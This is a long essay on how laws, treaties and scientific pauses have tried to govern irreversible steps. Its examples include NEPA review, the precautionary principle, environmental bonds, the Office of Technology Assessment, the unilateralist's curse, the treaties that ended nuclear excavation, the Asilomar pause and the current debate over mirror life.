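Ira Rubinoff, a marine biologist who had warned about mixing Atlantic and Pacific species, proposed an independent "control commission for environmental manipulation" in *Science* in August 1968. Its members would come from several disciplines, and it would regulate all very large projects. The United States never created one. Rubinoff also failed to get money for his ten-year survey, which the Ford Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and three military research offices all turned down. A commission would have faced the same lack of data unless it could order studies and make someone pay for them.

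Rubinoff ended his article with President Kennedy's October 1963 speech, *Address at the Anniversary Convocation of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kennedy (1963) warned that scientists could now run experiments that "irreversibly alter our biological and physical environment on a global scale". He said that the government had worked out formal procedures for expert review and would try to publish the data so that scientists could discuss an experiment before anyone authorised it.

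He was probably referring to an order he had issued six months earlier, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963). It required any agency planning a large experiment that might have lasting effects on the environment to notify the President's science adviser early enough to change, postpone or cancel it, and to submit a detailed evaluation of its importance and possible effects. The adviser could demand more studies or run his own, and only the President could approve an experiment that might do significant or lasting harm. The order applied even if the agency was sure an experiment was safe, as long as other people were likely to allege otherwise.

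This rule was strong on paper but had two large gaps. The order was confidential and provided for telling the public about an experiment only after approval, although Kennedy's speech promised discussion beforehand. It also covered only experiments, so a company selling refrigerators that contained CFCs would not have had to notify the science adviser.

The table compares Kennedy's order with four later attempts to make someone ask in advance.

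| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Burden of proof | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's order, 1963 | The agency planning the experiment, then the President | Possible lasting effects, or likely allegations of them | The agency must justify the experiment | Yes |
| National Environmental Policy Act, 1969 | The federal agency proposing or approving a project | A significant effect on the environment | The agency must study the effects; challengers must show that it did so badly | Only until the agency completes its review |
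| Precautionary principle, Rio wording, 1992 | Governments | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Regulators need not wait for full proof of harm | Only where national law provides it |
| Assurance bond, proposed in 1990 | The developer | An application to start | The developer must show that no harm occurred to get its money back | Only if the developer cannot pay |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | Analysts working for Congress | A request from Congress | None | No |

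### A statement before every major decision

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in December 1969. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist advising the Senate, had argued that agencies would ignore a mere declaration of policy, so the law needed a step that forced them to act on it. That step became the environmental impact statement, a detailed study that a federal agency must complete before it carries out or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must cover the project's effects, the alternatives and, in the original wording preserved in the U.S. Code (2017), "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources".

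Agencies have often treated this last item as a formality. The Federal Highway Administration's 1987 guidance supplies a model paragraph that lists land, fuel, labour and cement. It adds that the land could be put to another use if needed, but that there is no reason to expect this. An engineer could copy the paragraph without asking what a particular road might permanently destroy.

Courts also used the clause to decide when an agency must do its study. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court considered oil and gas leases in two national forests in Montana. Some leases let the government forbid all surface activity later, so selling them committed it to nothing irreversible. The court required a full environmental impact statement before the government sold any leases without that power. The test is useful because it requires the study before officials lose the power to say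 no, which can happen years before anyone starts digging.

The most important early ruling concerned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which a decade earlier had chosen the site for its Alaskan harbour before commissioning the biological studies. In 1971 a company was building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The AEC's rules let its licensing boards ignore environmental effects that nobody had raised, and delayed the environmental review of plants already under construction until the owner applied to start operating. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that this approach made "a mockery of the Act". He reasoned that changing a finished plant would cost so much that the AEC and the company would probably accept the harm. The ruling required the AEC to consider environmental effects even if nobody raised them, and to do so before a plant was finished.

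The AEC rewrote its rules instead of appealing. The two reactors opened in 1975 and 1977, so the ruling changed the procedure without stopping the project. In 1989 the Supreme Court confirmed that NEPA governs only procedure. The Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency may still choose a terrible outcome if it has described that outcome honestly.

### Do the statements change decisions?

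Nobody can observe what an agency would have done without the Act, so the evidence comes mostly from case studies, interviews and checks on old forecasts. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. He found that the Act worked mainly by bringing biologists and other specialists into the agencies, where they could argue against bad projects early on. These specialists were effective when outsiders could sue, because their superiors then had a reason to listen. This suggests that limiting lawsuits also weakens the specialists.

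Much of the requirement's effect may never appear in an impact statement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that fewer than 1% of reviews were full impact statements. Agencies handled about 95% through categorical exclusions, lists of actions they consider harmless as a class. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen pointed out in 2002 that agencies often reduce a project's harm just enough to avoid needing a full statement. This may help the environment, but he complained that agencies seldom check later whether the promised safeguards worked.

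Few people check the forecasts in environmental impact statements. In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared predictions in 29 statements with what later happened. Few of the predictions were plainly wrong, but many were too vague to test. An agency that never tests its forecasts cannot improve them and may miss early signs of harm from a finished project.

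The Act's critics say that it takes too much time for these modest gains. The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the reviews, found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Lawsuits add to the delay, although the Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster approvals, found that agencies won about 80% of the 387 appeals court cases it counted between 2013 and 2022. Delay can also do lasting damage if it keeps a coal plant running while a wind farm waits for approval. Even so, an average over all projects is little help in judging whether four years is too long for the few that are irreversible.

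### How Congress and the courts narrowed the Act

The U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) includes limits on the length and duration of reviews that Congress added in 2023. An impact statement may run to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices. The agency has two years to finish it but may extend the deadline by as much time as it needs. The company behind the project may write the first draft under the agency's supervision.

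When an agency decides how thorough a review should be, it has to do new research only if the research is essential to choosing among alternatives and the cost and time are reasonable. If nobody knows whether the effects would be significant, the agency can start with a shorter assessment of up to 75 pages, due within a year. The ten-year survey that biologists wanted before the sea-level canal would be hard to fit into that schedule. An agency could call the survey essential and extend its deadline, but the project's sponsor could ask a court to review the delay.

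Congress also narrowed the clause on irreversible commitments to "Federal resources". Read literally, the clause requires an agency to list the federal land and money that a project would use up for good, but not a fish species that lives only in another country's waters. The agency must still describe the loss of the fish if it is a reasonably foreseeable effect, but the Act no longer requires it to say separately whether that loss would be permanent.

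In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations for carrying out the National Environmental Policy Act. One, from 1986, had required agencies to consider even unlikely catastrophic effects if credible science supported the possibility. Individual agencies can keep such a rule in their own procedures, but the council no longer imposes it on all of them.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 142-kilometre railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The responsible agency had written a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court wanted more on the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study those separate projects. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on a statement's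 scope and detail. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, considers this deference central to the case. An appeals court in Washington has since written that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", a line Turner quotes with approval in *The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Got It Right for A Change*.

Judges still intervene when an agency has skipped the review altogether.

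- **A road in a riverbed.** In September 2026 a court in Seattle temporarily halted about 100 metres of road that the National Park Service had allowed a county to build in the channel of the Stehekin River. The Park Service had used a categorical exclusion, but state biologists then found salmon spawning there. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Stehekin Road Project*, the judge thought the evidence of irreparable harm "not particularly strong" but the legal case strong enough to make up for it.
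- **A golf course in two pieces.** In October 2026 a court in Washington halted work on a public golf course because the government had apparently divided one redesign into two projects, each small enough for an exclusion. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Supreme Court's deference probably does not extend to decisions to use an exclusion.

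Both orders are preliminary, but they suggest that judges will still require an agency to ask the question, even if they no longer examine the answer closely.

Congress then went much further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved the bill in November 2026, and the House passed it on 1 December and sent it to President Trump, who had said he would sign it. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes its main provisions. The bill would give opponents of a project 150 days to sue, reduce the number who could sue, and limit what judges could order. It would also limit the federal government's power to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted.

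That last provision matters most for irreversible mistakes. In *A sweeping permitting reform bill is headed to the House* (Treisman, 2026), Wesley Furlong, a lawyer for the Native American Rights Fund, says that once officials approve a project "we are stuck with them forever". Supporters want agencies to give a yes or no in a reasonable time, and clean energy developers have reason to want permits that last. In August 2025 the Trump administration halted Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80% complete, and work resumed only after a judge allowed it. But a permit that nobody can revoke commits officials to a project earlier, on the day they issue it. By the logic of the Montana leases, they would then need to know more by that day, but the 2023 amendments give them less time to find out.

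### Acting without full proof

NEPA requires officials to describe a danger but gives them no rule for deciding what to do about it. The precautionary principle is meant to supply one. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on environment and development. The declaration states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental harm.

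This wording is weaker than people often assume, because it applies only after someone has identified a threat, the measures have to be worth their cost, and it doesn't require a ban. It rules out one argument, that harm is minimal because it is unproven, which Ernst Mayr accused the canal commission of making about marine life. Activists and scholars who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 produced a stronger version. They wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

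Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions but argues that the strong ones forbid every option. Suppose a regulator keeps a new heart drug off the market until its maker proves it safe. The delay protects patients from side effects, but others may die without the drug. Approving it and delaying it both threaten harm, so a regulator who must avoid every threat can do neither. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the more obvious danger and forget the other.

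In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he proposes two narrower principles instead.

- **Irreversible harm.** If regulators do not know how likely an irreversible loss is, or when it might come, they should pay something to keep their options open while they learn. This turns quasi-option value into a rule for officials.
- **Catastrophic harm.** Regulators should pay extra to avoid the very worst outcomes, even beyond the expected loss. Suppose a city faces a 1% chance of a flood that would cost $1 billion, and a barrier would cost $12 million. The expected loss is only $10 million, but the city may sensibly build the barrier, because a loss of $1 billion could ruin it. If nobody can estimate the odds at all, Sunstein would sometimes let regulators choose the option whose worst case is least bad.

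Both principles require regulators to check whether the precaution itself carries catastrophic or irreversible risks, choose the cheapest measure that works, and consider who pays. These conditions make the principles begin to resemble a careful cost-benefit analysis, and a regulator who dislikes a precaution can usually find a condition that it fails.

Some philosophers think Sunstein dismissed the general principle too quickly. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel argues that any usable version has to specify how bad the harm must be and how much evidence for it is needed. Regulators then apply the same test to the precaution. If there is good evidence that a chemical causes cancer and only speculation that its substitute does, the principle favours the substitute without contradicting itself. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006),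 limits the rule of avoiding the worst case to decisions where nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about the extra gains from taking the risk, and the risky option could have an unacceptable outcome.

These replies answer the charge of contradiction, but only by narrowing the principle. The heart drug fails Gardiner's second condition because patients care a great deal about what they stand to gain. The replies also leave regulators to decide how much evidence is enough, which is usually what people were already arguing about.

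Laws on chemicals show how moving the burden of proof works in practice. Under an American law of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that an existing chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, and in 1991 a court threw out most of it. The European Union's REACH regulation of 2007 puts the burden on companies instead. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must supply safety data before it may sell any. Regulators can also classify a chemical as being of very high concern because it is extremely persistent and builds up in living things, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic, which would allow them to act before harm appears. But in 2018 German officials reported that about a third of the company files they had checked for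 high-volume chemicals did not meet the regulation's requirements.

### Making the developer put money down

In 1990, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed shifting the burden of proof to developers by requiring them to deposit an environmental assurance bond before starting a risky project. The bond would equal the best current estimate of the worst damage the project might do. The authorities would return the money, with some of the interest, when the developer showed that the damage had not happened or could not be that large. Otherwise they would use it for repairs and compensation.

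Suppose a company with $20 million in assets wants to build a plant that has a 10% chance of poisoning a lake, which would cause $100 million in damage. A $5 million liner would prevent the poisoning. If victims can only sue afterwards, the company can lose at most its $20 million, so its expected loss is $2 million, less than the price of the liner. If it must first deposit $100 million to cover the damage, its expected loss rises to $10 million, and it buys the liner.

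The bond also gives the company a financial reason to research the possible damage, whereas ordinary rules give it a reason to avoid finding out. If the company borrows the $100 million at 8% and the deposit earns 5%, holding the bond costs it $3 million a year. If a $4 million study showed that the damage could not exceed $40 million, the authorities would return $60 million. This would save the company $1.8 million a year, so the study would pay for itself in a little over two years.

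The example also shows the liquidity problem. A company worth $20 million may be unable to borrow five times that amount, even if its plant would do far more good than harm. Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy made this objection in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), and also worried that the authorities might find excuses to keep the deposit.

American coal mining shows how governments respond to this pressure. Since 1977, companies have had to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before getting a mining permit. But some states accepted a large company's own promise in place of a deposit. When three of the biggest producers went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding.

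Setting the amount of the bond is harder still. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, after cyanide and acid had leaked into a river. The state held less than $10 million, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million, even though this kind of mine and this kind of damage were already known. In 1930, any estimate of the harm CFCs would do to the ozone layer would have been zero, because nobody had thought of it. And if officials had returned an asbestos company's bond after 20 years without signs of illness, the money would have been gone before most of the cancers appeared. Bonds therefore suit damage that people can imagine, price and detect within the life of a company. Money cannot bring back a lost species, though a large enough deposit might still discourage the project.

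### Early warning without power

In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. Most studies began with a request from a committee chairman and took a year or two. The staff then set out options for Congress but avoided recommending one.

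Some of the reports raised the right question well in advance. In 1988 the OTA examined the software for President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Engineers could never test the software under realistic conditions, and the OTA found a significant probability that it would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a war. Congress kept funding the research, but gave it less than Reagan had asked for. A 1993 report covered introduced species, Rubinoff's subject, across the whole country. It counted at least 4,500 foreign species living in the United States, attributed $97 billion in losses to 79 of them, and described the federal rules as a patchwork. President Clinton set up a council to coordinate those rules in 1999.

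By then the OTA had closed. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to cut its spending, and some thought the office was slow and duplicated others' work. It cost about $22 million a year. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber argued that the staff had survived for two decades by staying neutral between the parties. This made their reports credible but also meant that few politicians owed them anything when the budget came up.

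Agencies probably had less reason to hide data from the office because it had no power to stop their projects. But Congress could ignore any warning, and the office might never study a danger that interested no committee. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a team to do similar work for Congress, and that team has no power to delay a project either.

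## Can treaties and moratoria stop a step that one actor could take alone?

A US environmental review does not bind Russia or China. If several governments, companies or laboratories can each take the same irreversible step, restraint by most of them may not be enough, because the most optimistic one can decide for all. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

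*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits as an example of the unilateralist's curse. The curse resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that everyone else who could have bid thought the item was worth less. The unilateralist's curse arises even when everyone wants what is best for all and nobody is biased.

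Suppose a step would do $1 billion more harm than good. Several actors each estimate its value independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 billion. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the step is worthwhile. If N actors each follow their own judgement, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step |
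|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With five actors, the chance that at least one takes the step is 58%. If the five voted and kept to the result, a majority would approve the step only 3% of the time. Voting helps less when their errors are not independent, for example because they have all read the same faulty study.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that actors pool their evidence, or that each demand a better case before acting alone. In one version of their model, in which such steps are as likely to be good as bad, someone who shares the power to act with one other person should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With three others, the threshold rises to 1. An actor can also obey a law or a group decision while still disagreeing with it. But national laws may only shift the problem from individual actors to countries,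 because the country that thinks best of the step will allow it.

It is also unclear who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to take the step leaves out the people it would affect, as well as anyone who decided years ago that the step was a bad idea and so never learned how to take it.

The main objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and concede that conformity might not have improved history overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes that concession central to its case against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that scholars were often too deferential for other reasons. The objection is also weaker for irreversible steps, because others can refute a maverick's false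 theory but could not recapture the rabbits Austin released.

### How treaties closed off nuclear excavation

Few actors could dig with nuclear explosives, which made agreement easier. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It allowed underground explosions unless they caused "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. American negotiators had wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions but dropped the demand when the Soviets objected.

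Taken literally, the rule on debris allowed little excavation, because every cratering explosion releases some radioactivity and the wind may carry it across a border. According to Pell, the AEC read the rule as prohibiting only radioactivity above internationally accepted standards. Both superpowers had reason to tolerate a loose reading, since both wanted to keep excavating. The AEC fired five excavation shots after the United States signed the treaty, and fallout from the Soviet Chagan explosion reached Japan in 1965 without ending the treaty. A canal through Panama would have been even harder to reconcile with the wording, because the United States would have controlled the explosions and even debris that stayed inside Panama would have been outside American territory.

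Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes. In return, Article V committed the nuclear powers to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, under international observation and at a price that excluded research costs. No country ever received a peaceful explosion under this arrangement.

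India had not joined that treaty. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Instruments can detect an explosion and estimate its size, but they cannot show what it was for. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

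Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on nuclear sales. Argentina and Brazil had long claimed that the 1967 treaty making Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone gave them a right to peaceful nuclear explosions. They gave up the claim in a 1991 agreement, in which they acknowledged that a peaceful device could not be technically distinguished from a military one.

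In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. It limited single explosions to 150 kilotons and groups of explosions to 1,500 kilotons in total, and gave each side the right to send observers to the larger groups. The plan for the Panama canal would have broken both limits, because its charges averaged about 570 kilotons and were grouped into 14 detonations averaging almost 12,000 kilotons. The two governments left single explosions above 150 kilotons for later discussion, but never agreed to allow them.

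The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned all nuclear explosions. China had wanted an exception for peaceful ones, and Article VIII was a compromise: ten years after the treaty takes effect, any member may ask a review conference to consider allowing peaceful underground explosions. The conference could agree only by consensus. Members would then have to adopt an amendment that ruled out any military benefit, and a single vote against would defeat it.

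| Treaty | What it forbids | What it permits or leaves to review | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Explosions in the air, in space or under water, and underground ones whose debris crosses a border | Other underground explosions | In force without an end date; France and China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation, 1968 | Any nuclear explosive in the hands of members without nuclear weapons | Peaceful explosions supplied by nuclear powers | In force; since 2000, members have read Article V in the light of the 1996 ban |
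| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions, 1976 | Single explosions above 150 kilotons, groups above 1,500 | Smaller ones, with exchanges of information and sometimes observers | In force since 1990 between the United States and Russia |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A possible exception for peaceful ones, after ten years in force | Not in force |

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The ten-year wait before a review has therefore not begun. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of blocking "spoiling" and treat it as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one reluctant country can stop a step that all the others want. Once the treaty is in force, blocking would instead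 protect the ban, because under Article VIII any single member could stop a review from permitting peaceful nuclear explosions.

The treaties were only part of the reason nuclear excavation ended. The United States had fired its last excavation shot in 1968 and the Soviet Union in 1974, after both had struggled with fallout, unstable ground and poor prospects of a usable result. The treaties' greater effect was to make a revival difficult. A government that wanted to dig a canal with nuclear explosives now would have to challenge several agreements, and probably its neighbours, before it started drilling.

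### Two pauses called by scientists

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter about recombinant DNA, or gene splicing. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause.

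About 140 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, so low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. In 1976 the NIH turned this approach into the containment rules described earlier, which were binding on its grantees, and in 1978 it began relaxing them.

Those conditions were harder to enforce than the pause had been. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA. The NIH also had no authority over companies that took no federal money, although many followed its rules voluntarily.

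Critics objected to the narrow range of people at Asilomar. Most of those present were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. Hardly anyone spoke for laboratory workers, ecologists or the public. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, asked in an open letter for wider participation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda.

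In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its own pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A panel of residents, none of them specialists in the field, studied the question for several months and recommended letting the work go ahead under the federal rules with some extra safeguards. This suggests that a broader meeting at Asilomar might have reached similar rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people who might bear the risk had no say.

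A more recent warning concerns mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use mostly right-handed sugars. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

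In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try to make a mirror bacterium without convincing evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had once regarded making such an organism as a long-term goal. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community then took up the question. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might miss it too. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, but the scientists concluded that a sufficiently robust one might still spread.

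They thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

Few people openly support making a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a bad idea, but reports that preventing it is proving difficult. Scientists disagree more about how large the danger is and which research to limit. British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's structure might help it evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to the Kazakh news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (kz24.news). Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on mirror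 molecules. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established way to decide which studies to restrict and which only to watch.

*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders, without restricting useful mirror molecules. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned of possible catastrophe, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss regulation, according to kz24.news.

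On 20 July 2026 the United States adopted the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for the research the government considers most dangerous. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points to a footnote that puts the creation of mirror organisms in the prohibited category, and Clemson University's summary of the policy gives the same reading. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it will weaken preparation for outbreaks, but those fears concern its limits on making existing germs more dangerous. Like the NIH's rules of the 1970s, a ban on federal funding does little to restrain a company or a foreign laboratory that takes no American money.

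A RAND report published in July 2026, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, proposes working with China and other scientific powers to build collective restraint. Its reasoning is close to the unilateralist's curse. Someone might build a mirror cell because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism, or want a weapon. Some laboratories have already said they aim to build one. If 200 laboratories could one day do so, and each independently had a 1% chance of deciding that the warnings were wrong and going ahead, the chance that at least one would try would be about 87%.

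The RAND report also argues that governments cannot rely on adjusting the rules as they learn, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA, because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. This argument is persuasive for the final step, but scientists can still learn a good deal before then, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

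### Does an abandoned idea stay abandoned?

In March 2026, while Iranian attacks were keeping most shipping out of the Strait of Hormuz, the newsletter ChinaTalk published *It's Time*, a mock open letter to the American defence secretary. It proposed blasting a canal around the strait with "a dozen thermonuclear detonations". The letter disowned the idea at the end, but on 15 March Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, shared it approvingly with his 2.5 million followers.

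The Daily Beast recognised that Gingrich was quoting satire and thought he had missed the joke. Mediaite's *Ex-GOP Honcho Says Trump Should Drop ‘A Dozen’ Nukes* presented the words as his own and didn't mention the satire. The following month, Keiner noted in Scientific American that Gingrich had not said whether he was serious.

At the spacing planned for Panama, a dozen charges would cut only about three kilometres of the canal in the letter. The letter's joke that the United States never ratified the 1996 test ban is accurate, but the country did ratify the 1963 ban, and a canal "through friendly territory" would raise the same problem with debris as the one in Panama. The post drew mostly ridicule, but a prominent politician had shared the idea without mentioning what happened when two governments tried it.

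Andrew Haverly of the Rochester Institute of Technology made a more serious proposal for a civil nuclear explosion in a 2025 paper. He suggested burying a device with a yield equivalent to 81 billion tons of TNT under the sea floor to shatter basalt, which would then absorb carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The explosion would be almost 500 times as powerful as all the charges for the Panama canal combined, and it would break the 1963 rule if debris reached international waters. No government has adopted the plan.

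Researchers have done more work on using a nuclear explosion to deflect an asteroid. In 2024, physicists at Sandia National Laboratories reported firing X-ray pulses at small mineral targets to imitate the push such an explosion would give. The 1963 and 1996 test-ban treaties ban nuclear explosions in space and make no exception for asteroids. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, governments would probably set the ban aside.

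### What makes a pause hold

A ban on nuclear excavation is easy to monitor because no government could hide a row of explosions large enough to dig a canal. The organisation set up to run the 1996 treaty already operates more than 300 monitoring facilities worldwide, although the treaty is not in force. The treaty bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose, so a government could not get around it by calling a bomb test peaceful, as India called its test in 1974.

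Laboratory work is much easier to hide. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until questions of safety and public consent had been settled. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Most of his colleagues learned of it only then. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may deter others but could not undo the change to the girls' genes.

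Few countries have ever been able to make nuclear explosives. In 1974 only a fairly small group of laboratories worked on recombinant DNA, and many depended on the same funders. Nobody can build a mirror organism yet, so governments can still agree on limits before any country has a programme it wants to protect. RAND's strategists warn that the materials are available worldwide and the skills are widely spread, so this advantage may not last.

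Demand matters as much as the number of actors. Nuclear excavation was easier to give up because few customers wanted what it could deliver. Biologists in 1974 badly wanted to splice genes, but the pause was to last only a few months. Demand for a mirror organism is weak so far because many of the useful products are molecules chemists can make without one. Most of those calling for limits propose keeping research on these molecules open, which gives scientists less reason to build the organism.

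The 1974 pause was also easier to accept because scientists knew when they would meet to reconsider it. The pause on mirror life would end with convincing evidence of safety, but nobody has agreed what evidence would count or who would judge it. A laboratory that wanted to go ahead could therefore decide for itself that the evidence was good enough.
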